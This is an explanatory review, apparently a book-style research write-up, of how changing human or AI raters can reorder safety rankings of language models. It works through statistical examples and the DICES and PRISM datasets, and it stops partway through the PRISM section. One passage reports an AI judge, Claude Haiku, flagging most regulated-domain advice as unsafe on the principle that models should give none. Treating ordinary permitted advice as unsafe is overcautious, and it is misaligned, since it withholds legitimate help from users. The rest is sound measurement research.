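# Do Safety Rankings of Language Models Survive a Change of Raters?

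## How a change of raters can reorder a safety ranking

A safety ranking orders language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how safe people judge their answers to be. Developers publish such comparisons when they release a model, academic groups publish them as benchmarks, and companies, hospitals and public agencies consult them when choosing a model. A person, called a rater, has to read and judge each answer because no instrument can measure the harm in a paragraph of medical advice or a joke about a religion. The group from which a study draws its raters, such as crowdworkers in one country, physicians or visitors to a website, is its rater pool. Often an AI judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, replaces human raters.

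Whether model A ranks as safer than model B depends on the pool of raters as well as on the models, though readers usually take the ranking as a fact about the models alone. Suppose a hospital in Manila picks A because raters in Ohio found fewer harmful answers in it, but Filipino patients reading the same answers would have objected to A more often than to B. The hospital has then chosen the model that its own patients find more harmful, and it could not have learned this from the ranking. This is a rank reversal, in which one pool judges A safer than B, another judges it less safe, and chance does not explain the difference. We need evidence to know how often reversals happen, but how they can happen is mostly a matter of arithmetic, which also shows which studies could have detected one.

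### From judgments to an order

The simplest way to turn judgments into a safety ranking is to compare models' harmful-answer rates. Researchers give every model the same requests, and raters or an AI judge mark each answer as safe or unsafe. A model's rate is the share of its answers marked unsafe, so a model with 32 unsafe answers to 400 requests has a rate of 8%. The model with the lowest rate ranks first. In red teaming, where people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output, the equivalent measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful.

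Other rankings use pairwise votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a public website where a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The designers chose votes over grades because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. Those votes measure general preference, not safety, but the same method works if voters are asked which answer is less harmful.

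To turn votes into a ranking, statisticians use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a single strength. If a is the strength of model A and b the strength of model B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A model's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the stronger model 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable, then ranks the models by strength. More elaborate versions add terms for ties and for the voters' demographic groups. Without the demographic terms, A's lead over B is the same for every voter in the formula. If half the voters strongly favour A and the other half favour B just as strongly, the two models get equal strengths and the results don't show the split.

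Chiang and colleagues also compute a confidence interval for each strength, and they rank one model below another only if the two intervals do not overlap. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the same website, points out that when the intervals do overlap, it is hard to tell which model is better.

Once two pools have each produced a ranking, Kendall's tau measures how well the rankings agree. It goes through every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

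tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones. Six models form 15 pairs, so if only two neighbours trade places, tau is (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87. Researchers who evaluate search engines often treat two rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as equivalent, but this threshold allows far fewer reversals in a short list. A single swap puts a list of six models below 0.9, while in a list of 28 models, with 378 pairs, 18 pairs can reverse before tau drops below it. Tau also gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, although someone choosing between the two leading models cares only about the order of those two.

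### Disagreement, shifted scores and changed places

People who write about rater effects often conflate three findings. Raters can disagree about whether a particular answer is harmful, one pool of raters can label a higher share of answers harmful than another, and models can change places in the ranking. Neither of the first two findings implies the third.

The longest record comes from research on search engines, which ranks systems by how relevant human assessors find the documents they return. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) found that assessors differed substantially over which documents were relevant, but system rankings based on different assessors' judgments correlated very highly. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with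 modern systems, using new judgments from eight researchers on 43 queries. The new judgments had an overlap of only 0.15 with the originals, and the systems' scores generally fell, but the rank correlation (tau) between the old and new rankings was about 0.90. Some systems built on the language model GPT-4o were exceptions and fell significantly in the new ranking. People may well disagree more about harm than about whether a web page answers a question, but these results show that disagreement among raters does not by itself make a ranking unreliable.

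On some safety benchmarks, scores vary with how AI judges are used, but at least part of the ranking stays the same. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark for models that handle both images and text, two AI judges scored 12 models. On one part of the test, the average attack success rate was 13.8% when both judges had to call an attack successful, and 30.9% when one was enough. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under every counting rule. *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that read and produce both text and images, reports that all five of its evaluators ranked the models in the same order, despite small differences in score.

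In *Just a strange pic* (2025), demographic groups of raters differed consistently in how harmful they found AI-generated images, both to themselves and to others. The researchers did not set out to compare image generators, so the finding doesn't show whether a change of raters would reorder a ranking of them.

Why a ranking can survive so much disagreement becomes clearer with a model from educational testing, where examiners have long had to allow for harsh and generous graders. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply this approach, called Rasch measurement, to ratings of hate speech. Adapted to the safety of language models, and simplified, it reads:

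log-odds that a rater calls an answer unsafe = harmfulness of the model + riskiness of the prompt + strictness of the rater

Strictness here means how readily a rater calls an answer unsafe. If one rater judges A's and B's answers to the same prompt, subtracting one line from the other cancels both the prompt and the rater's strictness, leaving only the difference between the models. A strict pool of raters will therefore report higher unsafe rates than a lenient one, but the same order of models. The hate-speech data roughly fit this pattern. Nine AI models had a much higher threshold than human raters for marking a comment as dehumanizing or violent, but they put the comments in nearly the same order of hatefulness, with a correlation of 0.92.

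Differences in rater strictness cancel out only if the same raters judge all the models. If one model gets lenient judges and its rival gets strict ones, strictness alone can decide their order. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend estimating each judge's strictness in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. Their formula also includes a judge's affinity with particular models, which does not cancel out. On MT-Bench, which tests general answer quality rather than safety, they estimated that GPT-4 as a judge favoured models from its own developer by 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. That would turn an even contest into one of 60 to 40, though they give no confidence interval.

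If every pool judges every model on the same answers, a change of raters can reverse a ranking only if the raters' reactions depend on which model they are judging, which the simple formula leaves out. Differences in how the models fail are enough to cause this, even if the raters have no favourite and don't know which model wrote each answer.

### When strictness flips the order

Suppose two models answer the same 100 requests. Model A gives 20 mildly harmful answers and no severely harmful ones, while Model B gives 5 mildly harmful answers and 5 severely harmful ones. Lenient raters who flag only severe harm would flag none of Model A's answers and 5 of Model B's, so they would rank Model A as safer. Strict raters who flag any harm would rank Model B as safer, because they would flag 20 of Model A's answers and only 10 of Model B's.

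| | Mild failures | Severe failures | Flagged by lenient raters | Flagged by strict raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The lenient raters rank A as safer, with 0 flags to B's 5. The strict raters rank B as safer, with 10 flags to A's 20. Both pools agree on which failures are worse and differ only in how bad a failure must be before they flag it. If raters flag every severe failure and a fraction q of the mild ones, A gets 20q flags and B gets 5q + 5, so the models tie when q is one third. Below that value A ranks as safer, and above it B does.

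The rating formula does not account for this flip because it describes each model by one number, which cannot show that one model has many small failures and the other has a few severe ones. The ranking cannot flip if one model has at least as many failures as the other at or above every level of severity, because that model then never has fewer flagged answers, wherever the raters draw the line. The example does not meet this condition, since A has more failures overall (20 against 10) but B has more of the severe ones.

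*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar flip. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once. One AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers under 12 differently worded sets of instructions that all shared one definition of harm. Under one wording, the harmful-answer rate was 7.9% for GLM-5 and 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested. Under another, it was 15.0% for GLM-5 and 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, reversing their order.

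Zhang suspects that some wordings made the judge stricter. Between these two wordings the rate rose for five of the six models, but for MiniMax M2 it fell from 2.6% to 0.5%, which greater strictness alone cannot explain. The gaps are also small, about eight answers in the first case and seven in the second. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, neither gap reaches two standard errors, so the flip could be due to chance. Overall the order was fairly stable, with a mean tau across the wordings of 0.89, which for six models means less than one reversed pair on average. DeepSeek V3 came last every time, and the models that traded places were mostly in the middle of the ranking.

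### When raters weigh harms differently

Strictness is how bad a failure must be before a rater objects. Raters can also differ in what they object to. Suppose A gives 12 insulting answers and 4 medically unsafe ones, while B gives 4 insulting answers and 10 medically unsafe ones.

| | Insulting answers | Medically unsafe answers | Flagged by pool 1 | Flagged by pool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
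| Model B | 4 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

Pool 1 flags every insult and half of the medical failures, giving A 12 + 2 = 14 flags and B 4 + 5 = 9. Pool 2 flags a quarter of the insults and all of the medical failures, giving A 3 + 4 = 7 flags and B 1 + 10 = 11. So pool 1 ranks B as the safer model, while pool 2 ranks A as safer. Neither pool is stricter overall, since pool 1 is stricter on insults and pool 2 is stricter on medical failures. A ranks as less safe whenever a pool's flag rate for insults is more than three quarters of its flag rate for medical failures.

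People can differ in the way the example requires. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, asked 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful posts on Facebook. For each kind, participants named the fine they would impose on the person who posted it and the sum the company should spend on removing it immediately. No two countries produced the same order. They largely agreed on the most and least severe kinds but disagreed more about those in the middle. Depictions of self-injury, for example, ranked 45 places higher in one country than in another. With only about 100 answers per item in each country, some of the differences must be noise, and the participants rated categories of posts rather than answers from language models.

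AI judges differ in this way too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), several judges gave similar ratings to answers about violence. But when the answers concerned advice in regulated domains, one of these judges, Claude Haiku, marked most of them as unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. A model that readily gives such advice would score badly under Haiku and perhaps quite well under the other judges. The wording of the instructions can also change the weights. In Zhang's experiment, rewording changed the harmful-answer rate by up to 39.6 percentage points for requests about copyright, but by no more than 5.4 points for any other kind of request.

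As with strictness, no reweighting can flip the order if one model has at least as many failures of every kind as the other. If a developer publishes failures by kind and severity, readers can therefore check whether a different pool of raters could have reversed a comparison, which they cannot do from an overall rate alone.

Plain error can have the same effect as a difference in values. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the attack success rate that a judge will report, on average, as

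reported rate = (share of harmful answers it catches) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

In their example, two systems each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Their figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. As a result, the reported rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which two automated judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but seldom made that mistake with other models. Collecting more answers does not remove this bias. Katoch and colleagues say of biased judges in general that more comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

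### When the test changes, or only the sample

Two pools can also produce opposite rankings even if all their raters would judge every answer the same way. This happens when the raters write their own prompts, because each pool then tests the models on different questions. Suppose model A fails on 2% of medical questions and 10% of political ones, and model B fails on 8% and 4%. A pool that asks four medical questions for every political one will measure a failure rate of 3.6% for A and 7.2% for B. A pool that asks four political questions for every medical one will measure 8.4% for A and 4.8% for B.

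For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people from 75 countries converse with language models on subjects of their own choosing and rate the replies. Groups of raters could therefore score a model differently because they asked about different subjects. The paper gives the example that men might ask about aliens more often and GPT-4 might be poor on the subject, in which case GPT-4 would score lower among men for reasons unrelated to their standards. But some people wrote nearly identical prompts, such as whether God exists, and their preferences still differed. The choice of prompts therefore does not explain all the differences in ratings, though these ratings measured preference and not safety.

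Red teams can also change the test by being more persistent. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time, attackers who try it once will nearly always fail. Attackers who try it 392 times and count one success as enough, as in a study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, will record a success 98% of the time. Comparing results from a persistent red team in one country and a less persistent one in another would therefore confuse the attackers' effort with the models' safety.

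Chance can also reorder a ranking. If two models have true harmful-answer rates of 10% and 12%, and each is tested on 100 requests, the safer model will come out worse in more than a quarter of such tests, even with the same raters. So if a second pool of raters tests the models afresh and finds the opposite order, that is very weak evidence that the change of raters caused the reversal. Sampling participants also adds noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the noise was large enough to spread collective preference fairly evenly over the top ten models.

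Models with close scores are also the most likely to change places when the judge is actually replaced. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how well AI systems that act in the physical world recognise and respond to risk. It kept the answers of five models fixed and replaced the AI judge, GPT-5, with two others. Claude Sonnet 5 produced the same ranking on both parts of the test. Gemini-3.7-Flash changed the ranking on one part, and only among three models whose original scores were within 1.9 points of one another.

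### What to ask of each study

These mechanisms suggest first checking whether the raters judged safety or said which answer they preferred, before accepting that a ranking changed or held. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected both kinds of judgment from more than 736 clinicians. The model they preferred most often, GPT-OSS-120B, also had the highest share of ratings marking a harmlessness failure, at 18.0%. Llama 3.3 70B, second from the bottom in preference, had 6.8%. The models did not all face the same mix of cases, and the researchers warn against reading these figures as a safety ranking. Even so, a reversal in preference between two pools of raters is weak evidence of a reversal in safety.

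If both pools of raters judged the same answers, neither the prompts nor chance variation in the models' replies can explain a difference between their rankings. If each pool wrote its own prompts, the ranking may change because the pools asked different things, and the study needs some way to separate that effect from differences in how they judged.

A study of one model can show that raters disagree or that scores shift, but it cannot show a change in ranking. A study of two models can show at most one reversal. With many models, some reversals will happen by chance. For example, 28 models form 378 pairs, and some of those pairs will have scores so close that their order changes between any two samples. If researchers test every pair without correcting for the number of tests, a few of these reversals will look statistically significant.

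Chance is the hardest of these to rule out, because comparing two separate rankings with their own confidence intervals does not settle it. Researchers have to show that the gap between A and B changes direction between the first pool and the second by more than the sampling of people and prompts would produce. If a hundred raters each judge fifty answers, treating the 5,000 judgments as independent makes it too easy to find a reversal. An equally common mistake is to conclude that the order held because a small study found no significant change, when the study may have had too few raters to detect one.

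## DICES: the same chatbot conversations rated in the United States and India

Safety researchers seldom have large, varied groups of people judge the same answers, because most projects pay for only three to five raters per item. In *DICES Dataset* (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had at least 60 people rate each of 1,340 chatbot conversations and recorded who those people were. The raters judged safety rather than which reply they preferred.

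### What the raters saw and answered

The conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people were told to provoke a chatbot from Google's LaMDA project into an undesirable or unsafe reply. Each has at most five turns. Aroyo and colleagues drew two samples: DICES-990, to compare countries and recruitment platforms, and DICES-350, to compare demographic groups within the United States.

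| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 93 in India, 80 in the US | 123 in the US |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters discarded for poor work | 13 | 19 |

For DICES-350, the team aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve groups, one for each combination of three generations and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Every rater judged all 350 conversations, whereas each rater in DICES-990 judged only some. The team then removed raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters in DICES-350.

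Raters read the whole conversation but judged only the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters could answer yes, no or unsure, and a single yes made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. With 16 questions, a rater who answered yes by mistake 2% of the time would therefore call 28% of harmless replies unsafe.

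Many of the replies are mild. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict human answers, reproduces a conversation from DICES-990 in which a user says they are fine and the chatbot answers that they don't have to talk to it. In-house experts judged more than 40% of the conversations in DICES-350 to be benign. The 104 raters of that set answered "safe" just over 60% of the time, "unsafe" 33% and "unsure" 6%.

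Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and the majority vote of the ordinary raters differed from the experts' label on 34% of them. The experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority rated them safe, and 4% safe when the majority rated them unsafe. A developer who replaced the experts with a majority vote of these raters would therefore report a harmful-answer rate 26 percentage points lower for the same replies.

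### India and the United States

The DICES paper gives results only for the American set. The published comparison of the two countries, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), measures how well raters agreed on the 990 conversations. It does not report what share of the conversations each country's raters called unsafe. The measure is a distance between the answers that two raters of the same conversation gave to the 24 questions, and it is zero if they gave the same answer every time.

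| Average distance between two raters | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Both platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.0183 | 0.0433 | 0.0297 |
| India | 0.0454 | 0.0817 | 0.0644 |

The size of the figures suggests that the distance is the share of coded positions that differ. If so, two Americans differed on about one of the 24 questions and two Indians on a little over two. Americans also agreed with one another significantly more than with Indians.

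The recruitment platform seems to have mattered about as much as the country. Indians on the first platform agreed with one another almost as closely as Americans on the second (0.0454 against 0.0433). Aroyo and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference between the platforms, but the second platform supplied only 12 raters from each country, too few to rule out a difference.

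Closer agreement may also only reflect fewer yes answers, because two people who almost never flag anything will almost never differ. Raters who said yes at random to 2.3% of the questions would differ about as often as the American raters did, and at 5.1% they would differ about as often as the Indian raters did. The Indian pool could therefore have been stricter, more divided, or both.

### Ethnicity, gender and age

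*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with a conversation from DICES-350 in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The gaps by gender (61% of women, 55% of men) and age (67% of Generation X and older, 55% of Generation Z) were narrower. However, the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce several ethnic gaps as wide among 350 conversations.

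To find the general pattern, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all 1,340 conversations. The model resembles the rating formula from educational testing, with terms for each conversation, each rater's strictness, and the rater's ethnicity, gender, age and education.

Ethnicity alone made no clear difference once the statistical model held the other characteristics constant. Gender had an 89% probability of making some difference, but a 38% probability of making a large one. Combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either sex. The paper contradicts itself on age. One passage reports that each step to an older generation was associated with 35% fewer safe ratings, but the discussion concludes that younger raters called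 more conversations unsafe.

These combinations add little to how well the model accounts for verdicts. With terms only for individual raters and conversations, it accounted for 59% of the variation. Adding demographics raised that to 60%, and adding combinations of demographics raised it no further. Groups may still matter despite the small gain, because an individual's strictness already includes whatever their group contributes. But a developer who knows each rater's habits learns little more from their demographics.

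The model has no term for country either. The closest thing to a country comparison is between the first round of DICES-990 and DICES-350. South Asian raters' share of unsafe verdicts rose much more between the two than White raters' share, which went from an estimated 7% to 13%. But the DICES-350 conversations were more harmful by design, and everyone who rated them lived in the United States, so the rise could come from the conversations, the change of country, or both.

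Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked whether members of a group agree with one another more than with everyone else. Their index is

group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and all other raters

The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A group index of 1 means the group has no distinctive view. To test a group's index, they shuffled the demographic labels among the raters many times and counted how often the resulting random groups scored as far from 1 as the real group.

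In DICES-350, the nine White men in the sample had the highest index at 1.26, the ratio of their agreement with one another (0.218) to their agreement with other raters (0.173). Asian women had the lowest at 0.54, so they agreed with other raters more than with one another. Neither age nor gender produced a significant result by itself. After a correction for the number of tests, only the index for White men remained significant. White men chose safe over unsafe by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters.

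Prabhakaran and colleagues found clearer differences between world regions when they applied the index to another dataset, in which about 4,300 people in eight regions rated the offensiveness of social media posts. The index was 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, both significant after correction. It was 1.04 and not significant for the region around India, so raters there did not share a distinctive view of the posts. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the comparison to a broad range of safety datasets and finds that cultural values matter to the labels. It recommends recruiting raters by cultural region as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, and advises against replacing human raters with language models.

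### Why DICES cannot show a reversal

DICES cannot show whether a change of raters would reverse a ranking of models, because all its conversations come from one chatbot. It can still show whether groups react differently to particular kinds of reply, which is how a reversal could arise. Suppose model A gives ten replies like those in the lynching conversation, and raters flag them at the rates observed there. Model B gives ten bad replies of another sort, each of which half of the White raters and half of the Black raters call unsafe. The average White rater would flag 3.6 of A's replies and 5 of B's, while the average Black rater would flag 7 of A's and 5 of B's, so the two groups would rank the models in opposite orders. The figures for A come from a real but hand-picked example, and those for B are invented. Testing for a reversal would require a second chatbot's replies to the same provocations,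 rated by the same people.

### Swapping one pool for another

Safety teams usually work with a handful of raters, so it matters how many labels would change if those raters came from a different group. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) simulated this swap in *Whose View of Safety?* using DIVE, a dataset about image generators, not chatbots. They recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, generation and ethnicity. At least 20 of them rated the harm of each of 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with its prompt, on a scale from 0 to 4.

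For each image, the simulation drew five raters from one group and five from everybody else. It averaged each set of five scores and labeled the image unsafe if the average exceeded a threshold. After 100 repetitions, the researchers counted the images that the group rated unsafe and the others rated safe in at least half of the draws.

In the bias category, which has 450 images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images that the other raters passed. Replacing the other raters with one of these groups therefore changed 5% to 6% of the category's labels. White raters passed 17 images in this category that the others flagged. In every category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged.

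Women seem to be stricter raters than men across the board, so replacing men with women would probably raise every generator's harmful-image rate and could leave their order unchanged. The ethnic differences threaten a ranking more because they were largest for bias, although South Asian raters also flagged several violent and explicit images that others passed. If one generator's harmful images are mostly stereotypes, another's are mostly gore, and their overall rates are within a few points of each other, the ethnicity of five raters could decide which one ranks as safer.

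Rastogi and colleagues did not compare generators, and DIVE would be a poor basis for doing so. Its images came from a contest to elicit unsafe output from generators, and the team favoured those on which raters trained in safety policy had disagreed. An ordinary test set would contain more clear cases, so fewer of its labels would depend on the pool of raters. However, the count omits images on which the two panels differed in fewer than half of the draws. A real safety team draws its panel only once, so the choice of pool could still change the label on some of those images.

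White men stood out in DICES, but by the same index the most distinctive raters in DIVE were young Black people, with those in Generation Z scoring about 1.4. A developer therefore cannot use one dataset to learn which groups to recruit for another.

### How steeply verdicts rise with severity

In the earlier strictness example, both pools agreed on which failures were worse. In *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used an earlier release of the DIVE ratings to examine whether real groups agree to that extent. For each score from 0 to 4, they took the images given that score and calculated the share that trained raters had called unsafe. If a group's scores track severity, that share should rise steadily with the score.

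Latinx and East Asian raters' scores rose least reliably with severity, although these raters separated clearly safe images from clearly unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. Across all groups, scores tracked severity less well for bias than for sexual or violent images. Trained raters' labels defined severity, so a low result may mean that a group ranks harms differently from the written policy, not that it ignores severity.

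Mishra and colleagues also simulated more lenient raters by lowering many of the higher scores, which left the relative order of the items largely unchanged. Simulating raters who gave severe items a random score above zero disrupted the order more. So a more lenient pool of raters distorts a ranking less than a pool whose scores follow severity only loosely.

In the strictness example, model A has 20 mild failures, while model B has 5 mild and 5 severe ones. If one pool of raters ignores severity and flags a quarter of all failures, A gets 5 flags and B gets 2.5 on average. If another pool flags every severe failure and a tenth of the mild ones, A gets 2 flags and B gets 5.5. Each pool raises 7.5 flags in total, so neither is stricter overall, but they rank the models in opposite orders.

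Homan and colleagues found a difference of this sort in DICES. The chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters it rose by only 11 percentage points. The estimate for Indigenous raters is based on ten people, whom the researchers grouped together despite their very different backgrounds.

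### Confused raters or different values

A sceptic could accept these numbers but argue that the differences between pools have little to do with values, and may instead come from vague instructions or inattentive raters. If so, better training would remove the differences and the worry about rankings.

Mishra and colleagues draw on a distinction that Röttger, Vidgen, Hovy and Pierrehumbert made in 2022 between two ways of collecting labels. Under the prescriptive approach, trained raters apply a written standard, and disagreement means someone made a mistake or the standard has a gap. Under the descriptive approach, researchers ask people for their own judgment, and disagreement is part of what they want to measure. DICES mixes the two. Its questions are detailed, but the team chose raters for their different backgrounds and treated their differences as information.

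DICES contains good evidence of careless rating. Nineteen people rated the 990 conversations twice, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. A typical rater answered about 10,000 questions in a round, so ten contradictions are trivial, but thousands are not. Because one yes makes a reply unsafe, a few such raters could noticeably raise a small pool's harmful-answer rate.

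Carelessness does not readily explain differences between groups, unless some groups were more careless than others. The shuffling test in GRASP addresses this only in part, since it can show that a group is distinctive but not why. The evidence that group values explain the differences in DICES-350 is modest, because only one of the many indices tested was significant, and it was based on nine men. DIVE provides stronger evidence because it had far more raters and used attention checks to screen out careless ones.

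Written standards and training reduce disagreement among raters but don't end it. Standards make raters more consistent partly by deciding in advance whose view of harm will count. In the contest from which Rastogi and colleagues selected their images, five policy-trained raters judged each of about 5,200 entries, and by the paper's counts all five agreed on 78% of them. Training also shifts raters' verdicts, though not always in the same direction. The experts in DICES flagged far more than the crowd did, whereas the trained raters in DIVE passed many biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful.

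Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to separate the causes by inferring each rater's unwritten rules from their labels. They used a language model to mark which features each DICES-350 conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. A program then searched for combinations of features that predicted each rater's unsafe verdicts. To check the method, they had an AI judge label texts under instructions to treat weapons as safe, and then drugs as safe, and found that the recovered rules reflected the difference.

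Comparing the rules of DICES raters with rules learned from the expert labels turned up three habits:

- Some raters called a reply unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot answered safely. They had misread the task.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

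The sceptic is right about the first habit, and clearer instructions should fix it. It may also be overrepresented, because the analysis appears to include the 19 raters whom the DICES team had discarded. Oesterling and colleagues class the other two as gaps in the policy, but concede that filling such gaps often requires a value judgment. For example, someone has to decide whether changing the subject is a safe response to a person who claims that the Earth is flat. In one such conversation, the typical Millennial rater called the chatbot's friendly change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The method identifies what raters disagree about but doesn't explain why they disagree.

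A rating habit, whether it comes from confusion or conviction, can reorder a ranking only if it affects some models more than others. If all models face the same prompts, raters who react to the user's words will add the same flags to every model, which narrows the gaps between models but does not reverse them. Raters who object to a change of subject can reverse them, because some models change the subject much more often than others. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, model A goes along with 5, changes the subject in 15 and refuses 80, while model B goes along with 10 and refuses 90. Raters who accept a change of subject will flag 5 of A's answers and 10 of B's, and rank A as safer. Raters who don't will flag 20 of A's answers and 10 of B's, and rank B as safer. A clearer instruction would make the two groups agree, but whoever wrote it would also be deciding which model ranks as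 safer.

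## PRISM: 21 models ranked by people from 75 countries

DICES had only one chatbot. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, covers 21 models and raters born in 75 countries. Its ranking changes with the raters, but it ranks the models by preference rather than safety. Participants judged how good each reply was, and safety was only one of several qualities the researchers asked about afterwards.

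### How participants rated the models

The team recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, 1,396 of them talked to the models. The team asked each person for six conversations: two about anything at all, two about something important to them or reflecting their values, and two about something controversial in their community. This produced 8,011 conversations.

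Participants wrote their own opening prompts and received replies from up to four randomly chosen, unnamed models. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the model they had rated highest. Following the descriptive approach, the researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good. They told the models to answer in about 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings, but the average reply was 89 words long.

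Only the British and American samples matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere the sample depended on who was available on Prolific, where every eligible African worker lived in South Africa. The regional groups are based on place of birth, so some don't represent the people living in a region well. No more than 18 of the 60 people in the Asian group lived in Asia.

### From ratings to a ranking

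Kirk and colleagues ranked the models with Pairwise Rank Centrality, which builds on a method that Negahban, Oh and Shah proposed in *Rank Centrality* (2012). They applied it to the opening turn, where several models answer the same prompt:

1. Split each set of ratings into pairs, called battles. Four rated replies make six battles.
2. Give the battle to the higher-rated reply if it leads by more than five points. Otherwise call it a tie and count it as a win for both models.
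3. For every pair of models, calculate the share of battles that each one won. A small adjustment, equivalent to one extra win for each model, keeps sparse results from producing a share of 0% or 100%.
4. Imagine a walker who starts at any model. At each step the walker picks one of the other 20 at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of battles that model won against the current one. Otherwise the walker stays put.
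5. Repeat this until the share of time spent at each model settles down. That share is the model's score.

The chance of moving from model A to model B in one step is therefore

P(A → B) = 1/20 × (share of the A–B battles that B won)

With three models, the fraction is 1/2. If A wins 60% of its battles against B and 70% against C, and B wins 60% against C, then in the long run the walker spends about 48% of the time at A, 32% at B and 21% at C. Beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one, because the walker spends more time at strong models and so has more chances to move from them to a model that beats them. If the win shares fitted the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, both methods would produce the same order.

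Turning ratings into battles also removes much of the effect of how strictly each person rates. Someone who rates two replies 5 and 20 records the same result as someone who rates them 70 and 85. But a lead of six points also counts as much as a lead of ninety. The five-point margin is based on cases where two models gave the same participant identical text, which sometimes happened. The two ratings then differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1.

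The ranking also depends on the method used to compute it. Rankings from Pairwise Rank Centrality and alternatives such as average ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.8 to 1.0 with one another. For 21 models, a tau of 0.8 means that two methods ordered 21 of the 210 pairs differently from the same ratings. The top and bottom of the ranking were relatively stable, and most of the changes were in the middle.

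### Which shifts exceed chance?

For the main ranking, Kirk and colleagues used 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. They then re-ranked the models within each region and highlighted three shifts.

| Region of birth | People in the dataset | Shift against the overall ranking | Battles per pair of models (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | palm-2 falls 4 places | 38 |
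| Africa | 118 | mistral-7b gains 7 places | 13 |
| Asia | 60 | llama-7b falls 7 places | 7 |

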